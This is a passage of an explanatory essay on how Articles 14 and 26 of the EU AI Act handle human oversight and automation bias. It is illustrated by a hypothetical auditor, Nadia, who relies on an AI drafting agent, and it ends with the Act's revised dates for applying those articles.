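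These provisions closely match the two conditions in the argument about Nadia. A reviewer who understands a tool's weaknesses can better judge when it may be wrong, and one who can override it has some control. But Article 14 doesn't settle who is to blame when an overseer misses something, and it sets no minimum time for a review. Nadia could know all about automation bias, have full authority to reject the draft, and still have time to read only 6% of the conversations.

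*Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on the providers of AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. It adds that a duty to make people aware of a bias is difficult to enforce. For Nadia, the context is mostly her deadline, which her employer sets and the tool's provider can't change. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator might decide that support includes enough time, but the meaning of "support" is open to dispute.

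These duties would cover Nadia's drafting agent only if the Act classed it as high-risk. If the system she audits is high-risk but her drafting agent is not, Article 14 protects the people who oversee that system in use, but not Nadia when she relies on her agent.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed it. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.
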